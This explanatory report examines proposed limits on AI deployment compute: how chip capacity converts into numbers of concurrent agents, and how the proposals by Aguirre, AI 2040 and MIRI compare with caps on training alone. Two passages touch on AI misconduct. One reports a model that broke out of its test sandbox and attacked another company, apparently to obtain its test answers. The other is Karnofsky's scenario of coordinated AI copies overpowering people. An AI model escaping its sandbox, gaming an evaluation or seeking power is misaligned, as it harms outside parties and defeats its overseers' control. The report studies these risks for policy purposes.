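# Limits on AI deployment compute: the risk reductions claimed for them and their economic costs

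## Deployment compute and the number of AI agents it can run

Deployment compute is the computing power that runs finished AI models, whether for customers or inside the company that built them. Many proposals to slow or contain AI would cap only the computing power used to build new models. A rule that restricts building models but not using them is called a training-only cap. Some proposals would also cap deployment compute, by total amount, growth rate or the speed of each system. A cap on deployment compute is called a serving limit.

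Advocates of limits on deployment compute expect them to restrict how many autonomous AI systems can run, slow the automation of jobs, keep people from gradually losing influence, and make large-scale misuse harder. Critics answer that running existing models yields most of AI's economic value and that cheaper measures give the same protection. Much of this disagreement depends on how much AI work a given stock of hardware can do. Estimates differ by factors of ten or more, mostly because of assumptions that are easy to overlook.

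### Training, inference and internal deployment

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. During training, the developer runs trillions of words through the model on many thousands of chips and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward good answers to set tasks. Inference means running the trained model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its output one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

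An AI agent is a running instance of a model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A single set of parameters in a rack of chips can serve hundreds or thousands of agents at once. The agent population is the number of agents running at the same time.

A model is trained once, but inference continues for as long as people use it, so inference for a popular model soon takes more computing than training did. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) compares the two roughly, leaving out constant factors. Training takes about N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text, and deployment takes about N times the number of tokens the model goes on to process. Deployment therefore overtakes training once the model has processed more tokens for users than it was trained on, which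 is around 10¹³ for a model of GPT-4's class. Google has claimed to serve 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware and economics of AI. At that rate, Google would serve 10¹³ tokens in under two and a half hours, though across many models, most of them presumably small.

Some of this compute goes to internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models, including for AI research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outsiders pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A rule that counted only customer traffic would exclude internal deployment.

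### Measuring compute

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A training run ends, so a law can set a threshold for its total FLOP, as the EU's AI Act does at 10²⁵. A deployed fleet of chips keeps answering requests with no set end, so the usual measure of its size is FLOP/s.

Chips vary widely, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022 that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. (The H100 runs faster at lower precision, which uses coarser numbers, so a figure in FLOP/s is hard to interpret unless the precision is stated.) The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that, by Epoch AI's count, the world had more than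 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total had grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The computing power sold each quarter has grown a little more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

One proposed serving limit stands at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or under 1% of the January 2026 stock.

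### Inference as a source of capability

Until about 2024, extra deployment compute mostly served more users, and the quality of each answer depended on training. With reasoning models, extra deployment compute has also improved the answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and its score on a difficult mathematics test rose with the compute it used on each problem.

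Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which is computing spent on the user's own task, from inference during training, where the developer runs a model in order to make a better one. For deployment he offers a rule of thumb, with each order of magnitude being a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times more pre-training, the long initial phase of training on text. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train could, with 10,000 times the usual inference, perform roughly like one that took 10²⁷. Ord cautions that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and that many techniques plateau, after which more compute adds nothing until researchers find a better method.

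The clearest example of inference during training is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves without looking ahead. A search procedure looked ahead by calling the network thousands of times per move, and so played much better than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's conclusions, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle over 40 days and 4.9 million games. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, far above any human. In Ord's terms, inference during training built the strong network, and inference at deployment added about 2,100 points. In early 2025 it was uncertain how far the same loop would improve language models, and Ord lists several ways it might fail (it may work only in mathematics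 and coding, for example). But where it does work, inference helps train the next model, so a limit on training becomes hard to separate from a limit on deployment.

Longer thinking also reduces the number of agents that a given set of chips can run. The chips that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it, but if each task needs a hundred times more inference, they can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Ord notes that one could equally say that the same number of copies work a hundred times more slowly. His starting premise, that pre-training might be stuck near GPT-4's scale, now looks doubtful. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI research finding that frontier training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. The trade-off between the number of agents and their thinking time does not depend on that premise.

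### From compute to agents

The conversion from hardware to agents is a division. The top line is the computing the hardware actually delivers, and the bottom line is what one agent consumes:

agents = (FLOP/s × utilization) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per agent)

Utilization is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves on useful work. FLOP per token is about twice the number of active parameters, because each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters for any one token. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them.

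For example, a hypothetical fleet with 10²⁰ FLOP/s running at 20% utilization performs 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. If its model has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An agent producing 50 tokens per second (nine or ten times as fast as a typical adult reads) then uses 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the fleet can run 2 million agents, or 20 per H100-equivalent.

None of these inputs is a constant of nature. Changing them one at a time moves the answer as follows:

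| Change to the illustrative case | Concurrent agents |
|---|---|
| None | 2 million |
| Utilization of 5% | 500,000 |
| Utilization of 40% | 4 million |
| 32 billion active parameters | about 6 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 200,000 |
| 35 tokens per second per agent | about 3 million |
| 500 tokens per second per agent | 200,000 |

Errors in the inputs multiply, so the estimated number of agents the fleet can run ranges from 5,000 with every unfavourable value in the table to about 18 million with every favourable one.

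Some of that spread comes from how agents are counted. The hardware fixes the total output of tokens, 100 million per second in the illustrative case, and the operator decides whether to divide it among many slow agents or a few fast ones. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, a company chooses speed. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading developer will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Counting only the copies would leave out most of what they could do. Older estimates have the same ambiguity. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of 300,000 parallel copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second, alongside a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed on the clusters of about 2027.

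The formula also leaves out the tokens that the model has to process as input, which include instructions, files and the record of the agent's own earlier steps. Epoch AI treats 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens as typical of a coding agent. If the hardware had to process all of that input afresh, it could run only about 77,000 agents instead of 2 million. In practice, operators cache the processed form of text that the agent has already seen. In one consultancy's logs, described in Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, 96% of all input to its coding agents was old conversation. At that rate, the hardware processes one fresh input token for each output token, and the illustrative fleet runs about a million agents. Caching therefore allows about 13 times as many agents in this example, but it requires memory to store the processed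 text.

### Why memory can run out before arithmetic

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and for agents the fetching is often slower than the multiplying. Epoch AI models inference in two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel and stores an intermediate result for every token in the KV cache. This stage requires a lot of arithmetic per byte fetched, so the chips' arithmetic rate limits its speed. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read the parameters and the whole cache again for each token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, usually limits the speed of this stage.

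Operators reduce the problem by serving many users in one batch. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up about 500 gigabytes in compressed form. At its rated bandwidth, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read them in 0.87 milliseconds, and one read serves the whole batch. But each conversation has its own cache, which has to be read separately. Epoch AI calculated that, with prompts of 8,000 tokens, larger batches raise the rack's output until there are about 870 simultaneous users. Beyond that, arithmetic speed is the limit, and extra users only slow each other down. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 test runs, it found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

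Memory capacity can also limit the number of agents. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of context, or about 4.5 gigabytes for an agent with 128,000 tokens, even though the model's designers compressed it. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory. After the parameters are loaded, it has room for roughly 2,900 such agents, though its rated arithmetic speed is enough for nearly 10,000 of them to write at 35 tokens per second.

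Context length matters more than almost any other assumption. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second a model like Kimi K2.6 could have produced on all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, some 3.4 million of them. For prompts of 8,000 tokens the answer was 20 billion, and for prompts of 128,000 it was 500 million. At 35 tokens per second each, that is 570 million sessions or 14 million, on identical hardware. (The analysis processes each long prompt from scratch, so it is harsh on agents that reuse a cache.)

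For this reason, FLOP/s is also an unreliable guide to agent numbers over time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares the installed base of AI chips in mid-2026 with that of a year before, using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so agents per unit of rated arithmetic rose by about three-quarters through hardware design alone. The 4.6-fold figure calls for some caution. According to a Russian-language account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index assumes agents with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache. On that workload, one GB300 counts as eight older H200 chips, but in a check with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects a smaller gain, about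 2.2-fold, from the GB300 to Nvidia's next generation.

Direct measurement would avoid many of these modelling choices. The AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now replays recorded coding-agent sessions on different hardware and counts how many agents each system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

### How many agents the chips of 2027 could run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI study by Li, gives the most thorough public estimate of how many AI agents could run at once. The estimate is based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, because its supply limits how many such chips the industry can make. Li and Bye project HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 and calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply. They then multiply by the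 number of agents one such chip can run at the same time. They count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33–171 million concurrent agents using frontier models. Test results for serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, imply about 1.9 billion on the same hardware. The least certain input is the number of agents per chip, which anyone can measure for an open model. Developers of closed frontier models do not publish their architecture. The study draws on memory supply, serving benchmarks and the cost of an hour of agent time, the last presumably as a proxy for what outsiders cannot observe. Given these gaps, the fivefold range in the frontier estimate is modest.

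These figures are best read as an upper limit on what the hardware could do. Data centres may open later than the chips ship, and training and experiments will occupy part of the hardware. Li and Bye use 20% as a conservative share for inference that earns revenue, which lowers the frontier range to about 7–34 million.

Li and Bye also convert agents to workers. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so 33–171 million agents supply the working hours of about 140–700 million people. The United States has some 100 million knowledge workers. This conversion counts only hours, although agents often work faster than people and the quality of their work varies. The result also depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tried dividing the available compute by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the rate it credited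 to the human brain, and got a count around 500 times lower than its own estimate. Any claim that equates an amount of compute with a number of workers therefore deserves suspicion unless it states the conversion used. These conversions estimate how large agent populations could be, not whether they would be dangerous.

### Shortage or glut

A serving limit has an effect only if the chips would otherwise have been in use. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought a shortage of chips was near, if it had not already begun. It estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year. It had only proxies for demand, but the number of tokens Google processes and one estimate of the total across all providers had both been growing about tenfold a year. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, those engineers alone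 would want 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300) would struggle to supply that at the longest context lengths. Anthropic had already cut its users' quotas at peak hours.

Epoch AI concedes that the proxies are weak. Token counts mix small models with large ones, and efficiency improvements both raise demand by making new uses affordable and lower it by moving old uses to smaller models. By October, Li and Bye were asking whether the chips arriving through 2027 might instead allow more agents to run than there is paid work for. The two views are compatible because the first concerns the hardware of 2026 and the second a much larger stock.

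When compute is scarce, a limit below installed capacity reduces the compute in use as soon as it takes effect. Epoch AI expects operators facing scarcity in general to keep their largest models for the best-paid work and move everyday users to smaller ones, and they would probably respond to a limit in the same way. The number of agents might then fall by much less than the compute does. When there is a surplus of compute, part of the cut would fall on idle machines.

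### Why a fixed limit loosens

A limit that restricts the number of AI agents today would restrict it less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The best available indicator of the pace is the price of a given level of AI performance. In *The plunging price of thought*, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, they find the cheapest model able to reach it at each date and count all the tokens it uses, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The price of reaching one score on a test of doctoral-level science fell from $0.30 per question in early 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later. If compute per task fell as fast as price,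 a limit that allows 2 million agents of some fixed ability today would allow 26 million a year from now. But price also falls when chips get cheaper, which doesn't loosen a limit written in FLOP/s, and when competition removes the premium that developers can charge at first for a new capability, a possibility that Hindustan Times stresses. The decline also slows, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% two years later, and high test scores are not the same as useful work. Compute per task has therefore probably fallen by less than 13-fold a year, though even a threefold annual fall would multiply the number of agents allowed under a fixed limit by 27 in three years.

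## Defining the limit and the training-only cap it is compared with

The effect of a serving limit is the difference between the AI work done under the limit and the AI work that would be done without it. Any estimate of the risk it removes or the value it destroys must therefore define both the limit and the alternative exactly. The alternative matters as much as the limit because a rule that restricts only training frees chips for serving, which raises the amount of serving that would happen without the limit.

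### Speed, total and growth

A cap on the speed of each AI system stops an operator from concentrating a very large amount of hardware on one task, whether by running a single model fast or by having many copies work together. It does not limit the number of systems. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s per system, the chips in the world in January 2026 could run about 150 systems at full speed, and a company that wanted more AI labour could start another system. The cap therefore limits how much one coordinated AI effort can do but hardly affects how much work AI does across the economy.

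A cap on total deployment compute, whether for a company, a country or the world, restricts the amount of AI work across the economy. But it applies equally to all work, so a million agents drafting advertisements use up as much of the allowance as a million searching for flaws in banking software. Operators can also fit more agents under the same cap by choosing smaller models or running them more slowly.

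A cap on growth gives people and institutions time to adjust, but it doesn't limit the eventual total. Under a cap of one doubling a year, the total could still grow about a thousandfold in ten years. The cap has no effect if the total would have grown more slowly than it allows.

### Aguirre's limits on each system

The figure of 10²⁰ FLOP/s comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute that goes into any output of an AI model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes while producing its outputs. Companies would also have to report models that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

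The definitions in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* start from what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph. For a given output, the graph contains every computation that could have changed that output if its own result had been different. It includes the model's training, the preparation of its data, and the work of any other AI model that contributed, going back until a human made a significant change to the input. The total is the output compute, which may not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The inference compute rate is the compute that produces the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs. Under these definitions, neither limit applies to the combined compute of a company's whole fleet or the world's.

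Two strangers who chat with the same model share its chips, but neither conversation can alter the other, so these definitions count their inference separately. They count inference together for agents that pass their results to one another. On the previous section's illustrative figures, a system at the limit could contain about 2 million cooperating agents, and any number of other systems could run alongside it.

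A system running at the rate limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach the total limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, if it worked in an unbroken chain in which every step built on the one before. It would reach the limit sooner once the model's training is counted. A person who makes a significant change to the input breaks the chain. Aguirre does not say what makes a change significant, though the effect of the total limit would depend heavily on that definition.

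For everyday use, he approximates the inference compute rate of a network doing inference at a steady rate as roughly the speed of the whole cluster. Suppose a public chatbot runs on a cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents and answers millions of unrelated users. The approximation puts it at twice the limit, even though each conversation is far below the limit under the definition. A regulator who adopted the approximation would in effect cap the size of serving clusters, and an operator could comply by splitting one cluster into two.

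A smaller ambiguity concerns the units. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 is not ten times as fast as an H100 at the same precision, so he presumably used the B200's speed at a much lower precision. Unless the rule specifies the precision, the amount of hardware it allows could vary several-fold.

Aguirre would enforce the limits with security features built into the chips. A chip could carry a licence for a certain amount of inference, measured in FLOP or perhaps in tokens, and stop when the allowance ran out. Or it could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. He concedes that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules and that better algorithms might force regulators to lower the limits. In the first step of his worked example, the US government asks companies to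 stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP but does not ask them to limit inference.

He mainly wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He doubts that a limit would prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it were quite low, and he relies on legal liability and licensing to address that danger. His 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit is therefore weak support for claims that a serving limit would protect jobs or human influence.

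### Permits for compute and robots

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a sequel, *AI 2040*. It recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan includes cap-and-trade. Governments fix a total, issue permits that add up to it and let companies trade them, so the permits go to whoever will pay most.

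Accounts of the plan disagree about the size of the cap. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario, in which the countries cap their total production of robots and compute at fourfold annual growth. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs on the order of $200,000. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, nations use compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year.

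The fourfold figure is probably the rule for machines, and the single doubling is probably the intended ceiling for the economy. Other numbers from the scenario fit this reading. In the interview summary, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, a little less than a doubling. In a footnote that a reader quotes beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. The scenario's quoted wording gives fourfold growth, so that figure is the better statement of the cap itself.

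The cap is a very loose limit on deployment compute. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a cap of fourfold growth a year would not have constrained it. The cap starts to matter only if AI and robots speed up the building of chip factories, power plants and more robots well beyond today's pace. The American allowance for 2032 is more than 300 times the world's stock in January 2026. If all of it went to serving, it could run 100 billion agents at the illustrative rate of 20 per H100-equivalent.

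Commentators disagree about whether the economy would ever reach such a cap. The LessWrong reviewer expects growth of 30 to 60% a year under weaker restrictions than the plan's. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the projections overly optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would still work if the economic effects were much smaller. That may be true of the plan's rules on research, but with slower growth the permits might never become scarce.

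The permits also cover hardware whatever its use, so companies could shift chips from research to customers without needing more permits. Some proposals would encourage that shift. Kokotajlo suggests that early legislation include a minimum share of compute for customers, and IFP, a think tank, proposes incentives to move compute from risky automated AI research toward inference and new applications.

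A cap on national totals needs a rule for setting each country's share, and the LessWrong reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the robot deal to negotiate. An equal allowance per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to allowances based on how many robots each country already had.

Other writers have proposed tradable permits for compute with different aims. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, models his scheme on the European Union's carbon market. He would weight permits by risk and auction them, to give developers a financial reason to put safety first and submit to independent evaluation. Physical compute appeals to him because a regulator can measure it without making a subjective judgement about what a model can do. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to reward efficiency,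 because ever larger systems cost too much for academics and small companies and add to the environmental burden.

Compute permits reward efficiency, which works against a limit on the number of agents. A company that halves the compute per task can run twice as many agents on the same permits, and the more permits cost, the more it gains by doing so. To hold down the number of agents, regulators would have to cut the total number of permits as efficiency improved, or weight permits by something closer to the amount of work done.

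### Moratoria on data centres

A moratorium on new data centres caps growth in the buildings that house AI chips. Campaigners for local moratoria usually cite electricity prices, water and land, which have little to do with how AI agents behave. A moratorium would still restrict deployment compute if it covered enough of the world's building sites. It would also restrict training, since most of the chips can be used for either.

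A moratorium on construction would leave existing data centres running, and owners could replace the old chips in them with better ones. A limit on floor space or electrical power therefore loosens with every generation of chips that does more work per watt. Developers could also build in the next state or abroad, which may satisfy residents worried about the local water supply but leaves the number of AI agents running worldwide about the same. Assessing a moratorium would require estimating how much construction it prevents and how much it only moves elsewhere.

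### What MIRI's draft agreement allows

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction on the current path, has published the most detailed proposal for something close to a training-only cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

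Several well-known models are already above the upper threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

Anyone who owns more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place (16 cost around $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. This requirement doesn't limit how much inference the chips can run. Inspectors need to see the chips to tell whether they are running an existing model or training a new one. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would also be slow to break the main rule. On the illustrative figures, though, it could run about 320 agents.

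Scher and colleagues leave inference unrestricted partly to preserve the benefits of current AI and partly because controls on it would have to be more invasive. Their argument assumes that the halt comes before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe by running, or that could substantially automate AI development, they hold that the controls must cover inference as well. MIRI's text therefore offers little support for opposing serving limits on principle, since it argues that an early enough halt would make them unnecessary.

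Events since 2025 have weakened the case that a halt would still be early enough. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo discusses an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to its test. The harm fell far short of a catastrophe, but the model caused it while running, so a ban on further training would not have stopped it.

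*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, narrows the gap between a training cap and a serving limit. It sets the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for training and a lower one of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. It also specifies how to account for numerical precision, which Aguirre leaves open. Inspectors would count operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format used, whichever gives the higher total.

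The training-only cap's verification rules also affect inference. To distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training, the inspecting agency could restrict the chips' FLOP/s, their memory bandwidth, or the connections between them. If the agency still could not be sure, the owners would have to switch the chips off. Since memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text, restricting it could cut serving capacity considerably. The size of the cut would depend on the verification technology, so a cap that on paper covers only training might also limit serving by an unknown amount.

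The same draft would restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on better training methods that let AI use less compute to run. The number of agents each chip can run would then grow more slowly than it has so far. Training caps with and without these research rules therefore lead to quite different numbers of agents after a few years, even if both start with the same number of chips.

The scenario team's "Plan S" is a simpler alternative. In the version Kokotajlo describes, governments stop the creation of new models, while companies keep running existing ones and building data centres to serve them. He guesses that the following 20 years would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet. The rest of the assessment uses roughly this kind of training-only cap for comparison. It stops large new training runs but does not restrict inference or chip production.

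### One fleet, several baselines

A hypothetical fleet has 10 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the world's stock in January 2026. It uses 40% of its capacity to serve models and 60% to train them and do research, so its serving capacity is 4 million H100-equivalents.

Now suppose that governments adopt a training-only cap, so models no longer improve, and that operators respond by devoting 95% of the fleet to serving. The remaining 5% goes to small training runs and other permitted work. Serving capacity rises 2.4-fold to 9.5 million H100-equivalents. At 20 agents per H100-equivalent, the fleet could run 190 million agents, up from 80 million.

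A serving limit at the old level would hold capacity at 4 million. Compared with the day before any policy, nothing has changed. Compared with the training-only cap, serving capacity is 58% lower:

reduction = 1 − (capacity under the limit ÷ capacity without it) = 1 − (4 ÷ 9.5) = 58%

The 58% depends on assumptions about the alternative, as the table shows for the same limit of 4 million.

| Alternative to the limit | Serving capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Reduction due to the limit |
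|---|---|---|
| No new policy, today | 4 | 0% |
| Training-only cap, serving takes 70% of the fleet | 7 | 43% |
| Training-only cap, serving takes 95% | 9.5 | 58% |
| No new policy, after a year of 3.3-fold growth | 13.2 | 70% |
| Training-only cap at 95%, after the same growth | 31.4 | 87% |

The comparison also depends on the starting share. Li and Bye conservatively assumed that only 20% of compute goes to inference that earns revenue. If 20% were the true share for all serving, a training-only cap that raised it to 95% would increase serving capacity almost fivefold, and a limit at the old level would be 79% below the new baseline.

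Serving might not reach 95%. Customers may not want 2.4 times as much output from models that have stopped improving, except at much lower prices. Operators who expected to use new chips for training might also order fewer of them, which would slow the fleet's growth under a training-only cap. On the other hand, developers could use the freed chips for their own research by running existing models as researchers, which a rule that counts only training runs would not restrict. If some chips sat idle, the reduction in actual use would be smaller than the reduction in capacity.

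The benefits and costs of a limit must be measured against the same baseline. If the benefits include preventing 110 million extra agents, the costs must include the loss of the work those agents would have done. An advocate who measures the risk reduction from the 9.5 million level and the cost from the 4 million level will find a large benefit at no cost. A critic can make the reverse mistake by counting all the lost growth as a cost while comparing the limit's safety only with today's conditions.

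Governments could instead limit how fast serving capacity grows. If they allowed it to double each year from 4 million, it would reach 8 million after one year, 74% below the 31.4 million it would reach under a training-only cap with a growing fleet. If they allowed fourfold growth, it would reach 16 million, or 49% below. The fourfold limit is looser than the current trend in hardware, but it can still bind in the first year because serving under the training-only cap grows both from new chips and from chips that switch from training. Once nearly all the chips are serving, few are left to switch, and a fourfold allowance then grows faster than the fleet.

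### Objections to inference compute as a measure

One objection is that inference has no natural unit to regulate. A large training run usually has one developer and produces one model, whereas a serving cluster handles requests from many unconnected parties. A regulator can't tell from the cluster's total FLOP/s what any of them is doing, or whether one has spread a dangerous project over several providers.

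Aguirre's causal graph partly answers this objection, because it adds up only the computations that contribute to the same output. But applying it to a project spread over several companies would mean tracing which outputs went into which later prompts. Operators would have to keep and share records of their customers' work, whereas he envisages oversight with no direct access to data or models. The objection is weaker against a limit on total serving capacity. If the aim is to slow the automation of jobs, the relevant quantity is the sum of all the work, almost regardless of how many customers share it.

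Critics can also point out that inference compute is only weakly linked to capability. Performance improves fairly predictably as pre-training compute grows, but the gains from longer thinking are less regular, and Ord's rule of thumb for them is too rough for a regulator to determine from it when extra inference becomes dangerous. This is a serious problem for a speed limit meant to keep a system below some level of ability.

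Setting a limit on the number of agents requires only an estimate of the compute each agent uses, not a scaling law for intelligence. These estimates vary widely. A regulator could narrow the range by inspecting the models and measuring their compute use, but would have to do this again as models changed.

The line between inference and learning is also blurred, since developers run models in order to train better ones. The treaty draft addresses part of this by defining a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. Aguirre includes data preparation, and when a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, he adds the larger model's training to the total. Neither definition fully covers an agent that improves by saving notes on its own work and reading them later. This isn't training under the treaty draft because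 the agent's parameters stay the same, even though the agent may have learned a great deal from its user's point of view.

This difficulty is worse for a training-only cap than for a limit on all compute. Under a training-only cap, an operator gains by passing off training as inference, so inspectors have to be able to tell the two apart. If a single limit covered both, relabeling would not change the total. If training and inference had separate limits, inspectors would again need to distinguish them, because operators could relabel in either direction, depending on which allowance they had left.

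Measurement seems the most tractable part. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another, and meters there could report how much computation takes place without revealing its content. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments could use existing means of compute governance to enforce a tax on tokens at the point of sale, to offset the loss of tax revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers. Such a tax would make inference more expensive without fixing its amount, so it could replace a serving limit only if the regulator could predict how far demand would fall. It would also miss internal deployment, such as a developer running a model for its own research, unless the law also taxed tokens that are never sold.

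## Judging the effect on large populations of autonomous AI agents

A serving limit would hold down the number of AI agents, and some advocates hope it would keep them too few to overpower people. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they share its flaws. They can also exchange messages, divide up work and act faster than people can check. These advocates therefore worry that a large enough group could hold power that no single copy has, such as control over thousands of computers at once. Deployment compute determines how many copies can run, but it has little effect on whether the model has a dangerous flaw.

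### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks what would happen if AI systems about as capable as humans turned against people and coordinated with one another, leaving aside why they might turn against people.

In his example, developers build the first such system around 2036, and training it takes far more computing power than running it. The same computing power could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. They would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1, and would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run AI on less computing power, so their number might grow into the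 billions.

The calculation is a ratio:

copies running for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

On the illustrative figures used earlier, an agent needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year. A training run at Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore uses as much computing as 3 million agents running for a year. A run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP uses as much as about 3,000. Several hundred million agents would use as much in a year as a training run of around 10²⁹ FLOP.

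But operators can run a model on far more chips than they trained it on. Li and Bye estimate that the chips of 2027 could run 33–171 million agents, which comes close to Karnofsky's number without a training run of that size. Under a training-only cap, the population could therefore approach the size he worried about while the models stayed at their present level of capability. Karnofsky, however, assumed systems that could do almost anything a person can do from a computer, so how much a serving limit adds depends on whether existing models are capable enough for their numbers to matter.

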